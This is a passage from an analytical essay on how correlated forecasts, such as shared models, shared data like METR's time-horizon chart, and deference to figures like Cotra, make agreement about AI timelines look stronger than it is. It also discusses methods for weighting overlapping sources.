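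Dietrich and List model jurors who interpret the evidence independently, each more likely than not to interpret it as an ideal observer would. They prove that as the jury grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches the chance that the evidence isn't misleading.

Suppose the evidence points to the right answer 80% of the time and each juror interprets it correctly 70% of the time. Each juror is then right 62% of the time, including when they misread misleading evidence and are right by accident. The table compares this jury with one whose members are also right 62% of the time but have independent evidence.

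| Number of jurors | Majority right, independent evidence | Majority right, same evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 11 | 80% | 75% |
| 101 | 99% | 80% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 80% |

Even a unanimous guilty verdict from ten million jurors justifies at most 80% confidence in this example, if guilt and innocence were equally likely before the trial and the evidence is equally reliable in both cases. Likewise, if ten LEAP panellists knew nothing about the Millennium problems except Hassabis's remark, their agreement could not be more reliable than the remark.

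Adding judges still helps when the evidence is hard to interpret. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models each expert's opinion as a weighted average of several pieces of evidence plus random noise. In this model, adding judges typically improves the group's judgment faster than adding pieces of evidence. But once there are enough judges to average out the noise, only new evidence can improve it further.

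Sources can also be correlated without using any of the same data. In Broomell and Budescu's model, the correlation between experts depends most on the correlation between the pieces of evidence. Suppose one expert looks only at coding benchmarks and another only at mathematics benchmarks, and results on the two have a correlation of 0.8. If neither expert adds noise, their opinions also have a correlation of 0.8.

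### Bias, shocks and noise

One model can cover both a source that makes many forecasts and many sources that forecast the same thing. Davies and Lahiri (1995), in *A new framework for analyzing survey forecasts using three-dimensional panel data*, developed it for economic surveys, in which many people forecast several years and revise their forecasts as each year approaches. The model splits an error into three parts:

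error = the source's own bias + a shock that hits everyone + individual noise

A source that is always too optimistic about AI has a bias. A surprise model release is a shock, because it makes everyone's earlier forecasts too low. Noise is the remaining error, such as a careless estimate on one question.

Suppose several sources forecast AI's scores on benchmarks, in percentage points. Their biases have a variance of 4, the shocks 9 and the noise 3, so the total is 16 and a typical miss is 4 points. If biases are independent across sources, shocks are independent across benchmarks and noise is independent everywhere, averaging has these effects:

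| Forecasts averaged | Bias | Shocks | Noise | Total variance | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast | 4 | 9 | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| The same forecast, stated 10 times | 4 | 9 | 3 | 16 | 1 |
| 10 sources on one benchmark | 0.4 | 9 | 0.3 | 9.7 | 1.6 |
| One source on 10 benchmarks | 4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
| 10 sources on 10 benchmarks | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.03 | 1.33 | 12 |

A restatement has the same bias, shock and noise as the original, so its error correlation with the original is 1. Two sources' forecasts for the same benchmark share only the shock, so their error correlation is 9/16, or 0.56. One source's forecasts for two benchmarks share only the bias, so their error correlation is 4/16, or 0.25. The hundred forecasts in the last row contain about as much information as 12 independent ones.

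For AI, even 12 is probably too high. The pace of progress affects many benchmarks, so shocks average out across them more slowly than in the table. Sources can also share a bias. If they all underestimate how fast a low benchmark score can rise, as Todd did, averaging their forecasts won't remove that error.

The model also applies to updated forecasts. A forecast made in January for the end of the year misses all the shocks of that year, while one made in July misses only those of the second half. If the two halves are equally eventful and the forecasts have no bias or noise, their errors have a correlation of 0.71. The July forecast is more accurate than both the January forecast and the average of the two.

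### Epidemic forecasts

During the COVID-19 pandemic, a hub run with the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention combined forecasts from dozens of teams. *Not All Accuracy Is Equal* (Dudley and Eisenberg, 2026) compared the errors of models that forecast weekly cases between July 2020 and December 2022. The average correlation between two models' errors was about 0.60. Sorting the models into three groups by similarity gave an average correlation of 0.82 within a group, and sorting them into four gave 0.91. Many pairs had correlations above 0.95.

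Some of this correlation came from shocks, such as a new variant, which could make every model's forecast too low even if the models had nothing in common. But a shock that hit every model equally would raise the correlation between all pairs, and models in different groups had weak or even negative correlations. Dudley and Eisenberg attribute the groups to similar methods and data, since most teams relied on counts of cases, hospital admissions and deaths. The grouping is imperfect because some pairs of models overlapped in different periods of the pandemic than others.

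Dudley and Eisenberg also quote an earlier study of 28 models that forecast deaths. The study measured error relative to a baseline that projected the latest figure forward, so lower is better and 1 means no improvement. The median model scored 0.87, the best model 0.67 and the combined forecast 0.66. Combining the models was therefore hardly better than using the best one, but it was still valuable because nobody could know in advance which model would be best, and the combined forecast was much better than the median model.

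The effective-number formula fits these results fairly well. For 28 models with a relative error of 0.87 and an error correlation of 0.60, it gives a relative error of about 0.68 for the combination. This is only a rough check, because the correlation comes from forecasts of cases and the relative errors come from forecasts of deaths.

Dudley and Eisenberg overstate how much independence would have reduced the error. They calculate that 28 unbiased, independent models, each with a relative error of 0.95, would have a combined error of 0.03. They divide the error by 28, but averaging independent forecasts divides the variance by 28 and the typical error by only the square root of 28, about 5.3. The correct figure is 0.18, still far below 0.66.

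### Three language models

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) measured the correlation between the errors of three older models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus. Each model received a question's title and background and returned a probability. Spiro subtracted the outcome from each probability to get the error, then calculated how the errors correlated for each pair of models.

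The mean correlation was 0.77. The questions had resolved between 2019 and 2025, so the models might have seen some of the answers in training. Spiro therefore repeated the analysis without the 154 questions on which all three models were right and extremely confident, and the mean correlation was 0.78.

Spiro concludes that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise", with an effective number of about 1.3. But for three sources with a correlation of 0.77, the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or 1.18. Spiro's 1.3 is 1/0.77, the ceiling for an unlimited number of such models.

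All three models gave probabilities that were too high on average, by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. The correlation doesn't reflect this important shared error, because it measures only whether errors rise and fall together around their averages. It would be the same if every model's forecasts were another ten points too high. Averaging the three models' forecasts would leave a bias of 11 points.

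### Why yes/no questions inflate error correlation

Correlating errors on yes/no questions makes even independent forecasters look almost identical. Suppose two forecasters predict events that each have a true chance of 50%. Each forecaster says 50% plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one's noise is unrelated to the other's. Both forecasters' errors are about −0.5 when an event happens and about +0.5 when it doesn't. The outcome adds 0.25 to the variance of each forecaster's errors and the noise adds only 0.01, so the error correlation is 0.25/0.26, or about 0.96.

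At that correlation, the formula counts the two forecasters as 1.02 sources. But averaging their forecasts halves the variance of the noise, as it should for two independent sources. The formula is correct about total error, which averaging hardly reduces because most of it comes from chance. But it doesn't show whether the second forecaster improves the estimate of the probability.

The next table gives the error correlation between two forecasters with independent noise in other cases.

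| True chance of each event | Noise of 0.1 | Noise of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| 80% | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 95% | 0.83 | 0.54 |

Better forecasters have less noise, so their errors are more strongly correlated by this measure even when they share nothing but the outcome. The correlation also depends on how uncertain the questions are, so figures from different sets of questions are hard to compare.

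This undermines Spiro's comparison of the models' error correlation of 0.77 with the 0.1 to 0.3 that earlier research found among people. The Metaculus community had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same 568 questions. If that much error was unavoidable, two people with otherwise independent errors could have a correlation as low as 0.3 only if each had an error variance of 0.28, which is worse than saying 50% every time. Competent human forecasters would therefore also have had an error correlation much higher than 0.3 on these questions.

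### Departures from a strong benchmark

A better test compares each source with a benchmark, a very good forecast of the same event, instead of with the outcome. The scorer subtracts the benchmark's probability from each source's and correlates the differences, or departures. In the example of the 50% events, subtracting a benchmark of 50% leaves only the forecasters' noise, and the correlation falls from 0.96 to the correct value of 0.

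This approach doesn't require a belief in true probabilities. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) treats a forecast as an estimate of the outcome rather than of the event's true probability, because the idea of a true probability is controversial. A scorer who doubts that true probabilities exist can still ask whether two sources differ from the best available forecast in the same way.

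Spiro's published figures allow a rough estimate of how correlated the three language models' departures from the Metaculus community forecast were. The estimate assumes that the community's Brier score of 0.084 was all unavoidable chance, and that its misses were unrelated to the models' departures. Each pair of models then shares 0.084 of error variance because of the outcomes. The models' own error variances, after removing their average biases, were about 0.16, so even models with independent departures would have an error correlation of about 0.52. Removing the shared 0.084 gives the correlation between departures.

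| Pair of models | Error correlation | Estimated correlation of departures |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 0.75 | 0.49 |
| Claude and Gemini | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Mean | 0.77 | 0.52 |

With a correlation of 0.52, the three models count as about 1.5 independent sources. This estimate depends on how much of the community's error was unavoidable. If that amount was 0.06 instead of 0.084, the correlation is about 0.64 and the models count as about 1.3 sources. In both cases, Spiro is right that the three models are worth far less than three independent sources, but they are much less interchangeable than they would be at a correlation of 0.77.

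The size of their disagreements supports this. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* that the squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus a term for how much they disagree. Spiro's figures imply that two of the models typically differed by 25 to 30 percentage points on a question. Averaging all three would therefore have given a Brier score of about 0.150, better than the 0.161 of Claude, the best single model.

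Other studies find shared errors with methods that avoid the problem of chance outcomes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. More accurate models did so more often, as did models from the same developer. Aitchison and colleagues compared models' forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions and found that GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while Grok 4 differed more. Similar forecasts don't prove shared error, though. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) found correlations of 0.38 to 0.70 between the forecasts of different AI advisers and notes that shared market conditions may explain part of the correlation.

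### Choosing the benchmark

A noisy benchmark makes sources look more alike than they are. If the benchmark in the 50% example had independent noise of 0.05, that noise would enter both forecasters' departures from it and give them a correlation of 0.2. This is much better than 0.96, but a scorer should still use the most accurate benchmark available that doesn't include the sources under test.

A benchmark that shares the sources' errors has the opposite effect, because subtracting it removes those shared errors. Spiro looked for signs that language models had influenced the Metaculus community, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but their general movement toward the correct outcomes explained this. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one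 it estimated.

People and models could also share errors because the models learned from human writing. Spiro compared their average biases in five subject areas and found a correlation of 0.87 on questions that resolved before ChatGPT's launch and −0.28 on later ones. Spiro takes the earlier figure as a sign that the models inherited human biases, but chance outcomes may explain much of it. If unusually many of the 16 earlier technology questions resolved No, for example, both people and models would look too optimistic. Both correlations use the same model biases, apparently calculated mostly from the earlier questions, so shared outcomes would raise the earlier correlation more than the later one.

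A shared error in the benchmark is a serious possibility for forecasts about AI. Superforecasters, the public and most experts all underestimated progress in the 18 months before October 2026. If the superforecasters' median were the benchmark, an expert who made the same underestimate would show no departure from it. A scorer can find such errors only by comparing forecasts with outcomes, and needs outcomes from several periods to tell a lasting bias from a single shock.

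## When many experts rely on the same model of AI progress

Comparing forecasts with outcomes can reveal shared errors, but the outcomes of long-range AI forecasts come years too late for anyone deciding what to believe now. Until then, how forecasters arrived at their timelines (forecasts of when AI will reach some advanced level) is the best clue to whether ten similar timelines should count as ten sources or one.

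### Sharing data, a model or an authority

Forecasters who use the same data share any measurement errors in it but may draw different conclusions. Forecasters who adopt the same model share its assumptions about how progress works but may put in different numbers. People who defer to the same person share everything that went into that person's forecast, including unwritten hunches.

*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* illustrates the difference with sample answers about a well-known report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. Someone who says "I plugged my own numbers into the bio anchors framework" has adopted Cotra's model, while someone who says "I just defer to Ajeya’s timelines" has adopted her conclusion. If both give a median of 2040, a survey that collects only dates will record identical answers.

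The difference matters when someone finds a mistake or changes their mind. If a benchmark contains an error, everyone who used its data should revise their forecasts, but someone who put other data into the same model need not. If Cotra changes her mind, people who defer to her should too, while people who used her framework with their own numbers have no reason to revise their forecasts unless her reasons also apply to them.

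### When agreement is evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman set out the case for ignoring dependent agreement. In outline, it runs:

1. An expert's agreement is evidence for a claim only if the expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false.
2. An expert who would repeat a model's result whether or not it was right is equally likely to agree in both cases.
3. So that expert's agreement is not evidence for the claim.

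Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proves this with Bayes' rule. Suppose expert X has an 80% chance of forecasting AGI by 2035 if it will arrive by then, and a 20% chance of making the same forecast if it won't. X's forecast multiplies the odds by 4, which takes someone who started at 50% to 80%. If expert Y then agrees, the odds change by a further factor:

chance that Y agrees with X if the claim is true / chance that Y agrees with X if it is false

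If Y is equally good and independent, this factor is also 4, and the probability rises to 94%. If Y always copies X, the factor is 1 and the probability stays at 80%. The factor is also 1 if Y repeats X's view only 40% of the time, regardless of whether it is true. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

Few experts copy so blindly, and Goldman's argument allows for that. Y might start from X's reasons, look for objections that X never considered, and agree only after answering them. Y's agreement is then more likely if the claim is true than if it is false, so it adds some evidence. Coady goes further in *When experts disagree*, arguing that the principle behind Goldman's argument is not true in general and that the formal proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey, another philosopher, stresses that people who take a view from someone else can stay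 alert for reasons to give it up. Choosing whom to follow can also take judgement. A forecaster who compares five models and picks one provides some evidence for it, even if they repeat its output unchanged.

How strongly an expert's adoption of a model suggests that it is sound depends on how much more likely experts are to adopt a sound model than an unsound one. Suppose they adopt sound models 90% of the time and unsound ones 60% of the time. Each independent adoption then multiplies the odds that the model is sound by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5.

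| Experts who independently check and adopt the model | Odds multiplied by | Probability that it is sound, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 77% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 88% |
| 10 | 58 | 98% |

Adoption is much weaker evidence than an independent forecast, since it takes more than three adoptions to match one expert with a factor of 4. Ten adoptions are still useful evidence if the experts checked the model separately. But if they all checked the equations and nobody checked the data, their agreement is little evidence that the data are right.

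Rejections are also evidence, and each one counts for more than an adoption. An expert rejects a sound model 10% of the time and an unsound one 40% of the time, so each rejection divides the odds that the model is sound by 4. If seven of ten experts adopt the model and three reject it, the probability that it is sound falls from 50% to 21%, because seven adoptions is closer to the six expected for an unsound model than to the nine expected for a sound one. Because people who reject a model often publish nothing about it, a reader might see only the seven forecasts that used it, and would then put the probability at 94%.

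Readers often can't tell how experts reached their views. John Pollock, another philosopher, suggested to Goldman that people should treat such experts as independent until they learn otherwise. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field often take their views from the same third person. The history of AI timelines supports Goldman's view.

### The biological anchors report

Cotra wrote the biological anchors report in 2020 for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The report estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI as capable as people, using comparisons such as the computing capacity of the human brain. It then estimated how fast the computation available for training would grow, and so when there would be enough. The median date was about 2050.

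Supply depended mainly on how much companies would spend, how quickly computation would get cheaper, and how quickly better methods would reduce the computation needed for a given result (algorithmic progress). Astral Codex Ten's February 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, judges that Cotra got spending and prices about right but put algorithmic progress at 30% a year, when it turned out to be 200%.

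Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who rebuilt six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019. They measured how much computation each needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model, and found that this amount halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, partly because researchers can directly optimise for a narrow, well-defined test, which they could not do for an AI that would transform the economy.

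A halving every 16 months is progress of 68% a year. Measured in ratios, about two-thirds of the total error comes from the gap between the paper's 68% and the actual 200%, and the rest comes from Cotra's adjustment from 68% to 30%. Another forecaster who used the paper's figure without adjusting it would still have made most of the error. The figure was too low for this purpose because matching AlexNet had become an easy task with little room left for improvement, and algorithmic progress is much faster on hard tasks.

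The mistake was large enough to determine the forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's assumptions implied that AI would improve 3.6-fold a year, counting computation and algorithms together, while the real figure was 10.7-fold. A trillionfold gap takes about 22 years to close at the first rate and about 12 years at the second.

Other forecasters built on Cotra's framework. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy extended it to include AI speeding up AI research, which moved the median from 2053 to 2043. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) notes that Davidson's model and Epoch AI's GATE model both adopted Cotra's method for estimating how much computation AGI would require. Davidson's figure for algorithmic progress was also far too low. Anyone who concluded from the two Open Philanthropy dates in 2023 that two analyses had ruled out AGI by 2030 would have counted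 the same mistake twice.

Davidson's forecast was still worth more than a restatement of Cotra's, because it added the effect of AI on research, which moved the date in what now looks like the right direction. The structure the two forecasts share has also held up much better than the number they share. When John Crox put newer figures into Davidson's model in 2025, it gave a date of about 2030 for AGI.

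One would expect this if most people who adopted the framework had checked its logic and few had checked that number. Some critics did check it. The blogger nostalgebraist pointed out that the forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, correctly guessed that progress would be faster, and argued that the model was overconfident because it used single values for such uncertain quantities. Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's median.

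A commenter on Astral Codex Ten suggests instead that social pressure had more or less settled the answer in advance. If so, Cotra would have responded to a higher figure for algorithmic progress by adjusting something else until the date sounded reasonable again. The commenter doesn't claim to know which explanation is right. But if social pressure was the cause, forecasters with entirely separate data could have made the same error, and tracing their sources would not reveal it.

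### METR's time horizons

The most widely shared input to AI forecasts today is METR's estimate of AI time horizons, the length of task an AI can complete, usually at a 50% success rate. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) describes technology optimists, people who fear an AI catastrophe and chief executives all drawing support from METR's chart, although the chart covers only programming and AI research tasks.

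Some timelines extrapolate the chart directly. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year and takes this to suggest a median of three years to AGI. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, used the trend to forecast that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the forecast already felt much too conservative.

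Other forecasters feed the data into a larger model. The AI Futures Model, which Kokotajlo, Lifland and their colleagues published in December 2025, extrapolates time horizons to estimate how much computation an Automated Coder would need. An Automated Coder is an AI that could replace a company's whole programming staff. In April 2026, AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's and Lifland's dates earlier, partly because of a new version of METR's data.

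Forecasters can also use the chart as one consideration among several. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* explains why its author nearly doubled their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028. The reasons included METR's doubling times and the author's surprise at several new models. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* lists both METR's time horizons and the AI Futures Model among its sources. The AI Futures Model uses METR's data, so anyone who treats the two as separate evidence will count that data twice.

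All these forecasts share METR's measurement errors, which are large. METR (2026) gives a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Opus 4.6, the interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The original study had only about 170 tasks, and too few of them were long enough to test the newest models. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were getting harder to measure.

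An error in the level of the chart matters less than an error in its slope. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's benchmark with data on real work inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the tasks AI could handle at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. A constant ratio of 33 is about five doublings, so correcting for it would delay every forecast that depends on real-world tasks by about a year and a half if time horizons double every three and a half months, or by about three years if they double every seven. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would mean the slope is wrong too and the delay is longer. Either way, all of these forecasts would be too early.

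Forecasters who use the same data can still disagree. METR notes that the AI Futures Model is very sensitive to how quickly successive doublings of the time horizon get easier. There is little data on this, and changing the assumption can move the date of the first Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050. If two forecasters use METR's data and get similar dates, they must also have made similar guesses about quantities like this one. Their agreement is weak evidence for those guesses if they made them separately, but it doesn't show that the data are right.

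Forecasters can also share a model without sharing data. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) uses 8 parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model, and deliberately leaves out time horizons. Its median for automating 99% of AI research is in 2032. Two months earlier, Lifland's median for an Automated Coder, a somewhat different event, was mid-2032. These dates are not independent, because the simpler model is a reworking of the AI Futures Model and many of its inputs are educated guesses taken "from other AI timelines models and asking around". Their agreement suggests that the 2032 date doesn't depend on time horizons, but it is much weaker evidence that the assumptions common to both models are correct.

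A similar problem arose in August 2026, when Kokotajlo's team added two other ways to estimate when an Automated Coder would arrive. One used how much AI speeds up programmers, and the other used AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo noticed that all three methods gave nearly the same date and became slightly more confident. The three measures contain different information, but the same model turned each into a date and the same person chose the parameters each time. The team acknowledged that its members might unconsciously have chosen values that fit their existing views, although they had mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing.

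In November, the whole team moved its forecasts to 2027, mainly because of one METR estimate. Lifland and colleagues report that METR estimated Anthropic's progress at about twice its historical rate, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times that rate. If the true figure is near 1.3, the whole team will have moved too far, so their agreement is little more reliable than METR's estimate.

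### Whom people defer to

In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI risk, answered a survey about whom they deferred to on AI timelines. Each could name a first, second and third choice. The two most common answers were Cotra and the respondents themselves, each given at least twice as often as any other. Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano came next.

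Even these few sources were not independent. The organisers put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report in one cluster because they shared assumptions and arguments. In the report, for example, Cotra used Christiano's summary of an earlier study as a second source on algorithmic progress, so anyone who gave weight to both Cotra and Christiano would have counted part of Christiano's judgement twice.

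The survey probably understated deference. Respondents may have liked to think their views were their own, and one later wrote that much of what had felt like an independent view had trickled down from Cotra and Kokotajlo. Some of the people named less often may also have deferred to those named more often. The respondents were volunteers from two closely linked websites, so the results are weak evidence about AI researchers in general. The survey also predates METR's 2025 chart. Respondents to a new survey might report deferring to a dataset as often as to a person.

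### Why repeated evidence persuades people

Experiments suggest that many people don't discount shared evidence even when they can see that it is shared. The economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann (2019) asked people to estimate an unknown number from four equally reliable computer-generated signals. One group saw all four signals. The other group saw the first signal and three reports, each the average of the first signal and a different one of the other three. The second group knew how the reports worked, so they could have recovered the original signals with simple arithmetic.

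Suppose the first signal is 40 and the other three are 20. The correct estimate is the average, 25. The second group would see 40, 30, 30 and 30, and anyone who simply averaged them would get 32.5, which gives the first signal 62.5% of the weight instead of 25%. Many participants made roughly this mistake, while others fully corrected for the overlap. Most had the mathematical skill to get it right, and drawing their attention to the underlying signals greatly reduced the error. This suggests that stating which data an AI forecast uses could help readers.

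The psychologists Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil (2019) found a similar effect with written articles. Participants who read several articles that all relied on one primary source were about as confident in the conclusion as participants whose articles reached it from different primary sources. The effect persisted even when participants had just said that agreement among independent sources was more believable.

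### What a large survey can and can't average out

A survey of AI experts collects many opinions at once, which reduces sampling error, the error that comes from happening to ask some people and not others. It doesn't reduce an error that all the experts share. If the shared error is b, individual answers vary around the group's average with a standard deviation of s, and n people respond, then

mean squared error of the average = b² + s²/n

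This is another form of the ceiling on how much you can learn from dependent sources. Suppose AI researchers as a group expect a milestone five years later than it actually happens, and their individual answers have a standard deviation of 20 years. The next table applies the formula to the sample sizes of AI Impacts' surveys.

| Respondents | Sampling error (years) | Typical total error (years) |
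|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20.6 |
| 16 | 5 | 7.1 |
| 352 (2016 survey) | 1.1 | 5.1 |
| 1,580 (2024 survey) | 0.5 | 5.0 |
| 2,778 (2023 survey) | 0.4 | 5.0 |

In this example, with only 16 respondents, sampling error is already no bigger than the error they share, and going from 352 respondents to 2,778 barely reduces the total error. A published margin of error covers only sampling error, so the largest survey would look accurate to within a year when it was typically off by five years.

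Real shared errors can be much larger. If the September 2026 proof holds, the December 2024 median forecast of 2054 for AI solving a problem like the Millennium ones was about 28 years too late. Asking ten times as many similar researchers would have given nearly the same date. Todd notes that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people who expected such rapid progress. Marcus dismissed Schmidt's July 2025 forecast as "pure fantasy". Todd was more optimistic than most of the LEAP panel about mathematics benchmarks, but gave AI only a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

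AI Impacts published the December 2024 results in 2026, when the answers were well over a year old. They are good evidence of what researchers believed in December 2024, but they are not forecasts that the respondents had kept up to date.

A questionnaire can also create a shared error. At the end of 2024, the AI Digest survey gave participants a figure of $4.7 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The OpenAI part of that figure dated from August, and Epoch AI puts the year-end total at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. Out-of-date information could therefore explain about 40% of the gap between the forecast and the actual $30.4 billion. The rest arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold rather than 3.4-fold.

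### Wording and repeat respondents

Question wording can affect a survey's forecasts more than sampling error does, and a larger sample reduces only the sampling error. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the median date for AI outperforming people at every task was 2047, while the median for AI being able to do every occupation was 2116. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* also notes that answers differ greatly depending on whether experts are asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or for the year when it reaches a given probability. It concludes that most of the experts had not thought deeply about forecasting AGI.

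An occupation consists of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to explain as a real difference in when the two events will happen. If they would happen at about the same time, at least one of the medians is wrong by 34 years or more. Averaging the responses doesn't remove this error, but researchers can reveal it by randomly giving respondents different versions of a question and publishing the results for each. A survey that uses only one wording has the same problem, but readers can't see it in the results.

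LEAP instead questions the same panel repeatedly. Its panel of about 330 experts has about twice the sampling error of a survey of 1,580, but that hardly matters if the shared error is several years. Including both experts and superforecasters as separate groups should help more than a larger panel, because they might make different mistakes. But on the measures Todd graded, both groups mostly guessed too low.

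The main advantage of a panel is that it measures changes of opinion precisely. If people's answers in two rounds have a correlation of 0.8, subtracting each person's first answer from their second cancels out much of the difference between individuals. The change in the average then has only a fifth of the variance it would have with two fresh samples of the same size, so a panel of 330 would measure the change as precisely as two separate surveys of 1,650 people each. This works only for people who answered both times, and LEAP used only those people when it compared its two rounds on AI's impact. People who dropped out may have changed their minds differently.

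Repeat respondents add much less to an estimate of the panel's overall view. If all 330 answered twice, with a correlation of 0.8 between their first and second answers, the 660 answers would reduce sampling error only as much as answers from 367 independent people. AI Impacts' 2023 and 2024 surveys collected 4,358 responses in total. To estimate the current view, an analyst should count anyone who took part in both surveys only once, using their latest answer.

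### What surveys could ask

Surveys of AI experts usually ask for dates and probabilities without asking where they came from. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you’re deferring to* recommends that anyone who asks about timelines should also ask how people arrived at them. A survey could do this with four short questions:

- What probability would you give if you set aside other people's forecasts?
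- What probability do you give after taking them into account?
- Which person, dataset or model influenced your answer most?
- How would your answer change if that source turned out to be badly wrong?

Suppose 60 of 100 respondents give a median of 2040 because they defer to the same forecaster, while the other 40 give dates of their own, spread evenly from 2028 to 2038. The median of all 100 answers is 2040, and the median of the 40 independent answers is 2033. Either figure could be the better forecast, because the 60 may have chosen an excellent forecaster. But a reader who saw both would know that the 2040 result came from one person's analysis.

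Some forecasters already publish the view they held before deferring to others, so that people don't keep deferring to one another's deference. That view is hard to separate from the later one for someone who has spent years talking to other forecasters. The last question in the list partly avoids this difficulty because it doesn't require people to remember how they formed their opinions. A respondent might sincerely claim an independent view but then say that an error in METR's data would push their date back by five years. If most of the other respondents said the same, their forecasts would depend heavily on METR, even if they believed they had reached them independently.

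## Combining forecasts from sources that overlap

Suppose four of the five respondents to a survey say they used the same model of AI progress to make their forecasts. All four give a 70% chance that AI will do most programming by 2030. The fifth worked independently and gives 30%. A plain average of the five forecasts is 62%. Averaging the four first, and then averaging the result with the fifth, gives 50%.

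Averaging the four users first, which gives 50%, is better if they only repeated the model's forecast, but they may have checked and adjusted it. Suppose all five people typically miss the right probability by the same amount, and the fifth person's misses are unrelated to the others'. Then averaging the users first gives a smaller expected squared error only if the correlation between the users' misses is above about 0.38. The fifth person may also be a poor forecaster. Even if the four users' forecasts are exact copies, the plain average of all five has a smaller expected squared error once the fifth person's typical miss is more than 1.36 times theirs, because it gives the fifth person less weight.

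### Copies and near-copies

A rule for combining forecasts has independence of clones if adding an exact copy of a source never changes the combined forecast. The term comes from voting theory, where *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) defines it as the requirement that running a large number of similar candidates must not affect the result. The requirement doesn't extend to voters, since two people with identical opinions are each entitled to a vote. Forecasters have no such entitlement, because forecasts are combined for accuracy rather than fair representation.

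Several common rules fail the test:

| Rule | One 70%, one 30% | Four copies of the 70%, one 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 50% | 62% |
| Median | 50% | 70% |
| Treat each forecast as separate evidence | 50% | 93% |
| Average the users of each model first | 50% | 50% |

Most copies are not exact. If a rule merges only identical forecasts, a copier can regain full weight by changing 70% to 70.1%. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, call properties that cover only exact copies "very brittle" and look for weights that change smoothly as sources become more alike. Their main application is AI benchmarks that contain several similar tasks, but the mathematics applies to any items with a measure of distance between them.

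Berriaud and Wattenhofer show that smooth weights are harder to design than they look. Suppose one source stands apart and three others closely resemble one another. Splitting the weight group by group gives the outsider 1/2. If two of the three are much closer to each other than to the third, the third gets 1/4 and the other two get 1/8 each. If the three are equally alike, each gets 1/6. The third source's weight can thus change between 1/4 and 1/6 because of differences too small to matter. Berriaud and Wattenhofer therefore allow weight to shift among the sources near a new copy, and require only that the weights of distant sources hardly change.

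Someone still has to supply the distances by judging how much each pair of AI sources has in common. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (2026) applies the same kind of weights to news feeds that people flood with duplicate posts, and discusses how to explain to an author why a post lost weight. Anyone who combines AI forecasts could similarly explain a source's lower weight by naming the sources that share the weight with it.

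### Weights that minimise error

In 1969 the economists John Bates and Clive Granger showed how to choose weights for two forecasts from the size and correlation of their errors. For more sources, the calculation uses a covariance matrix, Σ. Its diagonal holds the variance of each source's errors, and the other entries show how each pair of errors varies together. If the sources are unbiased and the weights must add up to 1, the weights with the smallest expected squared error are

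weights = Σ⁻¹**1** / (**1**ᵀΣ⁻¹**1**)

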